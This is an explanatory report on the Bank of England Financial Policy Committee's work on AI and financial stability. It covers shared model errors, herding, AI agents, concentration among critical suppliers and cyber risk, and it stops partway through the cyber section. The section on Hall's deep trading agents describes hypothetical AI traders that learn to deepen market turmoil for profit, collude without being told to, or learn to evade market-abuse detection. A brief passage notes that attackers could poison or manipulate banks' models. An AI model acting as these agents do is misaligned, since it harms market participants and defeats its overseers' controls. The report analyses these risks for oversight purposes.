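# The Bank of England Financial Policy Committee's assessment of AI and financial stability

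## The Financial Policy Committee and its April 2025 report on AI

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. On 9 April 2025 it published *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report that considers how artificial intelligence (AI) could create such risks through lending and insurance decisions, trading, reliance on shared suppliers, and cyber attacks. The FPC proposed no new rules, but it set out what it would monitor and left open whether it would later call for further measures.

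### What the committee is and what it can do

The FPC exists because of the 2008 financial crisis. The government had to rescue some banks, and policymakers recognised that supervising banks one at a time was not enough, as the Bank explains on its *Financial Policy Committee* page. An interim committee started work in 2011, and the FPC has had its current legal status since 2013.

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, the FPC must help the Bank to protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system, mainly by finding, monitoring and reducing systemic risk. This is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide vital services such as payments, loans and insurance. The Act covers risks that arise abroad as well as in the UK, which matters for AI because its market is global.

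The FPC also has a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Act neither requires nor authorises the FPC to act in a way that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Each year the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, writes to the committee about how it should interpret these duties. In November 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, used *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) to ask the committee to keep considering the stability risks of widespread AI adoption and to support the "safe adoption" of AI in finance. The next year's letter, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), welcomed the committee's decision to include AI risks in its medium-term priorities.

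The committee normally has thirteen members. Six are Bank officials: the Governor, four Deputy Governors and the executive director responsible for financial stability strategy and risk. The Chancellor appoints five members from outside the Bank for their knowledge and experience. The other two members are the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate regulator, and a Treasury official, who has no vote.

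Parliament gave the FPC two main powers, to give directions and to make recommendations (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024, *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*). A direction is a binding instruction to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The FPC can give directions only about tools that Parliament has approved, which cover banks' capital, their leverage (how much they borrow relative to their own capital) and limits on mortgage lending. A recommendation can cover much more. The PRA and FCA must either comply with it or explain why they will not. The FPC cannot aim a recommendation at a named firm. In 2014, for example, it recommended a cap on the share of new mortgages that are very large relative to the borrower's income, and both regulators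 put the cap into effect. The committee can also make recommendations to other bodies, including the Treasury, but they have no legal duty to respond.

None of the FPC's powers of direction covers technology. To act on AI, it would have to issue a public warning, make a recommendation or ask the Treasury for a new tool. This can be slow. In 2021 the FPC advised that the authorities would probably need new measures to deal with suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Parliament legislated in 2023, and the regulators published their rules in November 2024. Their oversight of the first four suppliers was due to start on 13 July 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), about five years after the FPC's advice. This delay is relevant to the FPC's choice in 2025 to gather information before asking for anything new.

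### Who does what on AI

If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, the PRA wants to know whether errors in the model could endanger the bank. The FCA, which is responsible for conduct, consumer protection and market integrity, wants to know whether the bank treats its customers fairly. The FPC, which does not supervise firms or approve models, considers what would happen if fifty lenders relied on the same model and the model was wrong.

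The PRA handles AI through its ordinary supervision of firms, including the principles on model risk that it issued in 2023. It made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), so supervisors now regularly discuss it with banks and insurers. The FCA lets firms test AI with its oversight in schemes such as AI Live Testing. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on these schemes for its examples of good and poor practice. Earlier that year, after members of Parliament criticised the regulators, the FCA also reviewed AI in retail finance, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026).

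The division is not entirely strict. The head of the FCA and the Bank's Deputy Governor for prudential regulation both sit on the FPC, and the committee relies on the two regulators for much of its information about firms.

### How the Bank came to write the report

The Bank had been working on AI for about six years by April 2025. In 2019 Huw van Steenis, an adviser to the Bank's Governor, delivered *Future of Finance*, a review of how finance was changing and how the Bank should respond. From 2020 to 2022 the Bank and the FCA discussed AI with firms and academics in the AI Public-Private Forum. They then published a discussion paper on AI and machine learning, the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), and summarised the replies in a feedback statement, FS2/23. Some respondents had identified places where existing rules might need to change. In 2024 the Bank and the PRA explained their approach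 in a letter responding to the government's White Paper on AI regulation. Much of this work was about how individual firms should manage AI, whereas the April 2025 report was about the financial system as a whole.

### The reasoning of the April 2025 report

The FPC analyses AI as it does any other threat. Its analysis starts with a shock, such as a recession, a sudden fall in prices or a failed software update. How far the damage spreads depends on existing weaknesses. Some are within single firms. For example, a bank may depend on a faulty model or hold too little capital. Others are in the system as a whole, such as when many firms depend on one supplier, and these make the effects of weak firms worse. Households and businesses are harmed when an important institution gets into difficulty, an important market stops working properly, or a vital service such as payments breaks down.

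The financial system can be vulnerable even when each firm is well managed. Suppose twenty banks each need an AI model for customer payments, and all choose the same supplier because it is the most reliable. Each bank may be safer than it would have been with another supplier, but a single failure can now stop payments at all twenty. The FPC attributes this kind of problem to firms often lacking the information or incentive to consider the whole system when they make decisions. Microprudential regulation, which is concerned with the safety of individual firms, can therefore achieve this aim and still leave the system at risk. Macroprudential policy, which is concerned with the stability of the whole system, is meant to address the remaining risk.

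This argument would apply to many technologies, but the FPC thought AI deserved separate treatment because of four features. Advanced models can change as they take in new data, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Their outputs can be hard to predict or explain. They need vast amounts of data, whose quality and relevance firms struggle to check. And they may come from a small number of suppliers, because the most powerful models are so expensive to build. Freely available open-source models work against this concentration, and the FPC did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. It added that AI could pose significantly greater risks if firms let models act by themselves instead of using them to assist staff.

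The committee named four areas of concern:

- In banks' and insurers' core decisions, a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans or insurance.
- In financial markets, AI could lead traders and investors to take similar positions and to act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.
- Among suppliers of AI services, trouble at one of a few dominant providers could interrupt vital services if firms could not switch quickly to another.
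- In cyber security, AI could make attackers more capable and give them new weaknesses to exploit inside financial firms, although it could also strengthen firms' defences.

The FPC did not present this list as complete. It mentioned that AI might ruin some companies' business elsewhere in the economy and leave them struggling to repay their lenders, but judged such longer-term effects too uncertain to assess. It did not analyse the share prices and borrowing of AI companies, which became a major subject of its later work.

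Almost everything in the report is conditional. The FPC described how AI could cause harm and supported this with episodes that did not involve AI, such as the mispricing of debt before 2008. It cited no case of an AI system causing a financial crisis and did not estimate how likely one was. The committee therefore put monitoring first, saying it needed better evidence to judge whether further measures were warranted, what they should be and when to introduce them. One possible measure was to adjust its existing work on borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks if AI made investors behave more alike.

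### How the Bank monitors AI

AI is harder to monitor than mortgage debt, for example, which the FPC can measure from lenders' returns. Firms use AI in their internal processes, and its effects may not show up in market prices or measures of a bank's capital until something has gone wrong, so the Bank depends heavily on asking people about it.

Bank staff talk informally to traders and fund managers about how they use AI, which the Bank calls market intelligence. The section of the April 2025 report on trading firms and hedge funds is based on such conversations. Supervisors also collect information from the banks and insurers they oversee, and a general Bank survey on threats to financial stability tracks changes in opinion. In April 2026 the survey showed a significant rise in the number of firms that named AI as the hardest risk to manage, as Davidson (2026) reported in *BoE Finds More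 Finance Firms Challenged By AI*. This kind of evidence arrives quickly, but outsiders can seldom check it, and firms may become more worried about AI without the risk itself having increased.

The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA launched in May 2025, is more formal. It brings officials together with banks, insurers, technology companies and academics about four times a year. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the February meeting list workshops on four topics: dependence on a few AI providers, new and high-impact uses of AI, how to explain what generative AI does, and whether AI could speed up the spread of a crisis. Some members asked whether AI-driven markets posed any danger that older forms of computer trading did not. Others doubted the value of a "kill switch" for a system that goes wrong, since turning the system off might also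 stop payments. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which supply the sector, both had people at the meeting, and they have an interest in what the consortium concludes about dependence on suppliers. The members' views are not Bank or FCA policy.

By April 2025 the Bank was giving staff AI assistants for tasks such as summarising documents and writing code. It was also building tools to help supervisors and its regional agents extract information from large amounts of text. An internal committee oversees this work, and the Bank expected what it learned to inform the FPC's thinking about AI in other institutions.

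The FPC also listed sources of information it might add if the risks grew, including reports of AI-related incidents, closer supervisory work on particular uses such as lending, and exercises to explore how the whole system would respond. Critics have since argued that the authorities should have begun such exercises sooner.

### What the AI Survey can show

The Bank's most systematic source is the AI Survey, which it ran jointly with the FCA in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of the 118 firms that responded were using AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. In the 2022 survey, 58% were using it. The 2026 survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank and FCA published the results on 26 October.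 The survey received 196 responses, including 105 to the full questionnaire, and 86% of firms were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026).

The figures of 58%, 75% and 86% do not reliably show the path of AI adoption in UK finance, because the respondents are not a representative sample. The regulators also warned that changes in who answered and in the scope of the survey limit direct comparison. Of the 118 respondents in 2024, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. AI was used by 95% of insurers, compared with 57% of the group that includes exchanges and payment firms, so a survey with more insurers would have shown higher adoption even if no firm had changed anything. In April 2025 the FPC said it wanted more answers from sectors with few respondents.

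A government survey from early 2025 found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites this figure beside the Bank and FCA's 75%, though the two are not directly comparable because the government's figure includes estate agents and property companies. But the government also found that large firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. Large firms probably make up a greater share of the Bank and FCA's respondents than of the sector, so the 75% may overstate adoption across the sector.

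The term "using AI" is also difficult to interpret. The 2024 definition was broad enough to include statistical methods that banks have used for years. Gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees to make a prediction, was the most common type of model that year, at 32% of all uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. In 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The change is probably real, given its size, but the categories differ because the earlier figure is a share of "use cases" and the later one is a share of "systems". The 2026 survey also included detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves to reach a goal. In April 2025 the FPC had described agents as not widespread. By 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed some,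 mostly with little autonomy.

The FPC considers the share of firms using AI less important than where and how they use it. That share counts a small lender with a chatbot the same as a global bank with dozens of models. According to Wraight, almost half the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems in 2026, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of all the systems. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning that a failure could significantly affect the business. This was down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems had grown. The Bank and FCA publish only anonymous, aggregated results, so outside readers cannot tell whether the ten heaviest users are the banks the financial system most depends on, or how many of them use the same models for important decisions.

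## AI in lending, insurance and trading decisions

Banks rely on models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and insurers rely on them to estimate how likely customers are to claim. Two of the FPC's four concerns in April 2025 were that many such models could share the same errors and that AI-driven traders could act alike.

### How a shared error could spread

By April 2025 insurers were widely using AI to set prices and decide whom to cover. Banks were more cautious, and in a Bank of England report that month the FPC described AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy overall. Some lenders, however, used established methods such as gradient boosting to screen applicants, score them, set interest rates and decide how much to set aside for losses.

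A shared error could begin in an open-source model component or a data library that many firms use. Suppose thirty lenders use a component trained mainly on data from years of low interest rates. Their models predict that 2% of a certain type of business loan will default, but 6% default once rates rise. A lender that loses half of what it is owed on each default would set its interest rate to cover an expected loss of £10 million on £1 billion of these loans, but would lose £30 million.

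While rates stay low, the loans look profitable, so the lenders make more of them, and borrowers in difficulty can refinance with another lender whose model contains the same error. When rates rise, all thirty lenders take losses at once. If only one had made the mistake, its competitors could have taken over its good customers, but now they are all short of capital and cut lending, so even sound businesses struggle to borrow. This weakens the economy and causes more defaults. Depositors and investors may also lose confidence in lenders that have not reported losses, because they suspect the same problem there.

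Insurers that make the same error might charge too little for some risks and all take losses when claims arrive. They might also overestimate a risk and all refuse the same group of customers, leaving them unable to get insurance. The FPC added that customers could challenge biased decisions in court and win compensation, and that it may be hard to establish who is liable for an AI model's decision.

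### The comparison with 2008

The FPC compared this scenario with the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced debt. The comparison is apt in one respect, since many institutions before 2008 relied on the same credit ratings and on similar models, which underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once. Banks bundled mortgages and sold claims on the payments, which spread the error to investors around the world.

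But mispricing was only part of the cause, and the FPC said it "partly" fuelled the debt bubble. Banks also had little capital relative to their borrowing and depended on short-term funding that dried up, and few people knew who held the losses. A shared AI error would probably do similar damage only if similar weaknesses existed. UK banks now have much more capital. The FPC judged that they could keep supporting households and businesses even if conditions became substantially worse than expected, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

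The models behind the 2008 crisis shared errors even though they were much simpler than modern AI. AI might make shared errors harder to find because fewer people understand the models. In the 2024 AI Survey, about half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used.

At its March 2026 meeting, the FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as generative models or agents, for core decisions like lending and underwriting, partly because firms thought these models were too unpredictable and hard to interpret for the gains to justify the risk. The committee expected use to grow, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. Some firms already use older methods such as gradient boosting for these decisions, and the committee's finding does not rule out a shared error in those methods.

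### Why firms' own defences may miss a shared error

For banks, the main defence against faulty models is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024. It has five principles:

- A bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by the risk they pose.
- Its board and senior managers should take responsibility for model risk.
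- It should build and test models to a high standard and use them only for suitable purposes.
- People who did not build a model should check it independently.
- The bank should limit the damage from weak models, for example by adjusting their results or restricting their use.

The PRA applied the statement to UK banks, building societies and PRA-supervised investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It excluded smaller banks without that permission, UK branches of foreign banks, and insurers, which have separate rules.

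The principles cover any kind of model. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In October 2025 the PRA met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how to apply the principles to AI, including how to explain a model's results and monitor it in use.

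Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must also make named senior managers responsible for particular areas. Regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the FCA would apply this regime to AI agents, as The Star reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

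These defences should catch many errors confined to one bank. A shared error is harder to catch, because checkers usually compare a model's predictions with past data. If every bank's data come from calm years, a flawed model may pass the checks at all of them. The checkers also cannot see which models competitors use. A manager who chose the most popular and thoroughly tested product has probably taken reasonable steps, even if many other banks depend on it.

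Tools for explaining AI models help only partly. Many estimate how much each input, such as a borrower's income, contributed to a result. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, pointed out that the same simplified explanation can fit several subtly different models. An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal an error. For example, it might show that a model relied heavily on past default rates without showing that those rates came from unusually good years.

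DIGIT reported that in 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the AI Survey's full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Even perfect monitoring within each firm would not show how many firms depend on the same component. A supervisor that can compare models across firms is better placed to find this out.

### Herding and forced selling

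Financial markets can react within minutes, whereas an error in lending may take years to discover. Herding occurs when many market participants take similar positions and trade the same way at the same time. AI could encourage herding if investors use the same few models or data sets, or if they build their own models with similar designs. The danger is greater when investors have borrowed to buy their assets, because a fall in prices can then force them to sell.

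For example, a fund that holds £100 of assets, bought with £20 of its own capital and £80 of debt, has leverage of 5. If the price of the assets falls by 2%, the fund has £98 of assets and still owes £80, so its capital falls to £18 and its leverage rises to about 5.4. To return to 5, it can hold only £90 of assets, so it sells £8 and uses the money to repay debt.

If only this fund sells, the market will probably absorb the sale. But if many similar funds sell too, the price may fall by another 1%. The fund's remaining £90 of assets is then worth £89.10 and its capital is £17.10, so it must sell another £3.60. Each round of sales can cause the next. The amount a fund must sell is its loss multiplied by one less than its leverage. Each £1 of losses therefore forces £4 of sales at a leverage of 5 and £9 at a leverage of 10, while a fund with no debt does not have to sell anything.

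Hedge funds can unwind similar positions together even without AI. In March 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, some did so in UK government bonds. Hedge funds reduced their net borrowing against these bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, according to the Bank of England's record of the FPC's March meeting. The market kept functioning, and the FPC did not link the episode to AI. AI could make such an episode worse if it led more funds to hold the same positions or to sell at the same time.

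There is little direct evidence that AI has made investors act more alike. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked people in the industry about the risks of wider use of generative AI in capital markets. They named herding and market concentration most often, as the Bank of England noted in April 2025. Their answers show what they worry about, but not whether it has happened.

AI could also make markets more stable. Better use of data could help funds to manage their risks, so that fewer of them would have too much debt when prices fall. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates work by financial authorities, argued in 2024 that AI could help investment managers to offer more customised portfolios, which might make investors' holdings less alike. Before the April 2025 report, trading firms and hedge funds told Bank staff that they tended to build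 their models in-house and that no single technique generally outperformed the others. As long as no technique does, firms have less reason to adopt the same design.

### Hall's deep trading agents

Hall's 2024 speech is a thought experiment about what might happen if this changed. It is about "deep trading agents", neural networks with many layers that choose and carry out trades by themselves. Hall said these agents were a future possibility and that trading firms were right to be cautious about them.

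The speech describes two imaginary agents, Val and Flo. Val estimates what an asset is really worth, buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. If Val does this better than people can, investors will move their money to Val and human traders will leave the market. Prices should then reflect the available information more accurately. But as more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less and funds need more leverage to keep up their returns, so a surprise can do more damage.

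Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had Nobel laureates among its founders and used advanced quantitative methods. It nearly collapsed in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis caused market moves that its models had not allowed for. The US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Neural networks can also fail in ways that are hard to recognise. In 2014 researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, but a network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly turn a "buy" signal into "strong sell". The fund's managers might not know whether the model had made an error or found something important.

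Hall thought a shift to neural networks would make traders more alike in the medium term. Human traders can each take in only part of the available information, so they often disagree, which helps ensure that someone wants to buy when others are selling. If firms agreed on the best design for an AI trader and could feed it nearly all the relevant data, they would have little financial reason to invest in alternatives. Hall called this an intuition and accepted that AI might make markets more diverse at first.

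Flo makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that achieve a goal, in this case profit. If the largest profits in training come when markets are in turmoil, the training may favour actions that make turmoil worse. For example, Flo might sell an asset until its price falls so far that indebted funds must sell too, and then buy it back at a lower price. Nobody would have programmed this strategy, and Flo's managers might see no sign of it until a crisis.

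AI traders could also learn to collude without an agreement or instruction. When the same traders trade against each other repeatedly, each may earn more in the long run by holding back than by competing hard and provoking the others to respond. Hall cited an experiment by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who put AI traders with private information into a simulated market. In some versions, the traders earned almost as much as a full cartel would have.

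How they colluded depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned to use price movements as triggers for changing their behaviour, which can keep collusion going because a trader who stops colluding moves the price and provokes a response. When there was a lot, they learned to trade too cautiously. The collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. The experiment shows that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in real markets, which are far more complicated.

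Hall proposed that firms train deep trading agents extensively, test them alongside other agents in a simulated market, and set strict limits on their risks and losses. Human managers would watch for erratic behaviour and be able to switch an agent off. Firms would also train their agents to follow the rules against market abuse, repeat this training so that its effects last, and check that the agents are not merely learning to avoid detection.

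Stress tests should look for situations in which an agent would make a shock worse, as well as check whether the firm would survive. A less risky option is to use neural networks to look for trading ideas and simpler, more predictable programs to carry out the trades. Hall understood that some firms already did this.

In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, and added that they could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

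### How much autonomy firms give AI agents

The 2026 AI Survey measured how much firms let agents do by themselves. DIGIT reported these figures for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire:

| What the agents do | Share of firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within set rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
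| Act with broad autonomy and limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

A firm can have several types of agent, so the groups overlap. The 2% is about two firms. Agents for coding and office work were the most common, and 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. For each sensitive task, such as placing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% of firms expected to have agents performing it within the next year.

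In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. Comparing this with the 2026 figure does not show whether autonomy has changed, because the 2024 figure is a share of all the uses that firms reported and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A firm with one autonomous agent among a hundred AI systems would count fully towards the 2026 figure but would hardly affect a share of uses.

### The FPC's work on agents in 2026

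At its March 2026 meeting (record published 1 April), the FPC asked the Bank and the FCA to study AI agents in payments and financial markets. It reasoned that a firm might gain from using agents while others bore some of the harm, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. The FCA's *The Mills Review* similarly argues that risks shift from single firms towards the whole system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

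In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she thought this could change quickly, and that it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does. Existing rules apply to agents but were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

The FPC returned to the subject in November. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. The committee thought firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions, as Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

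One of its concerns was that agents could move deposits and investments faster. Banks lend out much of the money in their customers' accounts for years at a time, although many customers can withdraw it whenever they like. This works partly because most people seldom move their savings. An agent told to find the best interest rate or avoid risky banks could move savings at any hour. Even if every agent did what its owner wanted, thousands of them reacting to the same bad news could withdraw a large share of a bank's deposits before its managers or the authorities had time to respond.

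Deposits can already move very fast without AI agents. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. In March 2026 the PRA proposed changes to its liquidity rules that drew on the banking stress of 2023. The changes include having banks place collateral with the Bank of England in advance, so that they are better prepared to borrow from it at short notice. The proposals were not specifically about AI, but this preparation should help whatever causes a run.

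The FPC also found that it was unclear who would be responsible if an agent made a bad payment. If a customer's agent pays a fraudster, the customer may blame the company that supplied the agent, the company may blame the bank that made the payment, and the bank may reply that the customer authorised the agent. To settle such disputes, firms would need to know which system started the payment, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The Treasury planned to consult on how to adapt payment rules.

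Breeden raised the possibility of controls that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, also called for an AI kill switch. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price movements. But a pause can prevent investors from selling when they need to repay their debts, and a switch that stopped only AI traders could remove many of the buyers.

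The FSB, which Bailey chairs, consulted in June 2026 on twelve practices for responsible AI adoption, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The FSB cannot make binding rules, so the effect of these practices depends on national regulators and firms. Like SS1/23, the practices deal mainly with how each firm manages its own AI and may do little to prevent well-run firms from acting alike.

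The Bank is studying that problem in Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They are building a simulated market where large language models, the technology behind chatbots, manage investment portfolios. They will compare the models' decisions with those of simpler programs that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

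The one-page outline of the BIS's *Project Logos* also lists aims such as finding out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify shocks and whether changes to their design could prevent this. In June 2026 the BIS described the project as ongoing and had not reported results. The project studies language models that choose portfolios, so it may reveal more about herding than about the risk that an agent like Flo, trained to maximise its trading profits, would learn to cause instability.

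## Reliance on shared suppliers and the threat of cyber attacks

Financial firms buy much of their AI from outside suppliers, often the same ones their competitors use. In April 2025 the FPC listed suppliers and cyber attacks as separate concerns, but by July 2026 it saw them as closely linked, because an attacker who gets into a shared supplier may reach all its customers.

### What firms buy from suppliers

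A bank that uses AI may depend on several kinds of supplier. Cloud computing companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out the computers that run the AI. Other companies develop the models, and data providers sell information that the models need, such as credit histories or market prices. A software company may combine these into a finished product, and the bank that buys it may not know which model or cloud service the product uses. Two banks that buy from different software companies may depend on the same model without knowing it.

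Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check two million payments a day for fraud, and the supplier's service stops. The bank's staff can check only 20,000 payments by hand, or 1% of the total, so the bank must either hold the rest or release them unchecked. An outage at one bank inconveniences its customers, but if ten large banks lose the service at once, many employers cannot pay wages, and businesses that are waiting for money cannot pay their own bills.

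Changing supplier takes time because a bank has to connect the new model to its systems and test it before relying on it. A bank can protect itself against a developer's failure by keeping an open-source model that it runs itself, but if it rents the computers from a cloud provider, it still depends on that provider.

The FPC used the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI, as its precedent. CrowdStrike, an American cyber security company, sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart by themselves, and staff had to repair them one at a time. In October 2025 an outage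 in cloud infrastructure affected numerous financial firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

In the 2024 AI Survey, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the relationships with cloud providers that firms reported, according to the Bank of England. The equivalent shares were 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers. These figures do not measure how much computing firms buy or how much they depend on it, so a bank that keeps old files with a provider counts the same as one that runs its payments there.

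Wraight reported that by 2026 third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The size of the increase is uncertain because the respondents and the way the survey counted AI had both changed. The top three cloud providers held 79% of reported cloud relationships.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. In the 2026 survey, 77% claimed deep knowledge of systems they had built, but only 24% claimed it of systems from vendors. A firm that does not understand a product will find it harder to notice faults in it or to judge whether another product could replace it.

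Firms had a tested exit plan for only 35% of the supplier relationships they considered critical and hard to replace. An exit plan sets out how a firm would move to another supplier or do without the service. Even a tested plan may fail in a large outage, because each firm tests its plan alone. If fifty firms all plan to move to the same alternative supplier, it may not have the capacity to serve them all.

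According to Wraight, the technology trade body techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. By this standard, a bank could safely use a foreign supplier if it understood the service and could leave. The survey suggests that many firms cannot yet do either with confidence.

### The critical third parties regime

Before 2023, UK financial regulators dealt with the risk from shared suppliers mainly through the firms they supervised. They could require a bank to manage its suppliers, but one bank has little influence over a global cloud company and cannot see how many other banks rely on it. The FPC's advice in 2021 led Parliament to create a new regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

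The Act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). The regulators consulted on the rules in December 2023 and published final versions in November 2024, along with a supervisory statement, SS6/24, on how suppliers should comply.

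The rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. In November 2025 the City Minister, Lucy Rigby, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025). In January 2026 the committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

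The Treasury did not commit to this deadline in its reply. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of the Treasury's "apparent inertia" and said the powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle first, on 10 July, with effect from 13 July. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes an earlier period of gathering evidence and working with the suppliers. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). These five supply services such as investment software, market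 data and payment technology.

The committee's complaint was therefore out of date by the summer, although its concern about speed was reasonable. The UK regime had been in force for 18 months before the first designations took effect. The European Union's equivalent law began to apply in the same month as the UK rules, and the EU had designated 19 firms by November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). UK and EU regulators have since agreed to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers.

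The Treasury has only partly met the committee's demand regarding AI providers. By early December 2026 it had not designated any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud services, but the regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, so designating a cloud company does not automatically bring its models into the regime. The law does not limit how many more suppliers the Treasury can designate, but the Treasury expects the total to remain small.

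Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for financial firms, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident. Financial firms remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for failures.

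The regulators oversee only the resilience of these services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). For example, they would look at whether a model that many lenders use could stay available during a power cut, but not at whether its predictions are right. The regulators are still deciding who should pay for their work, and in November they asked for views on how to recover the cost, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

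### From the 2025 view of cyber risk to the surprise of 2026

Criminals could use AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages, for example. They might also corrupt the data that a bank's own model relies on, or manipulate the model so that it malfunctions. Banks, in turn, could use AI to spot unusual activity on their networks. In April 2025 the FPC did not say whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

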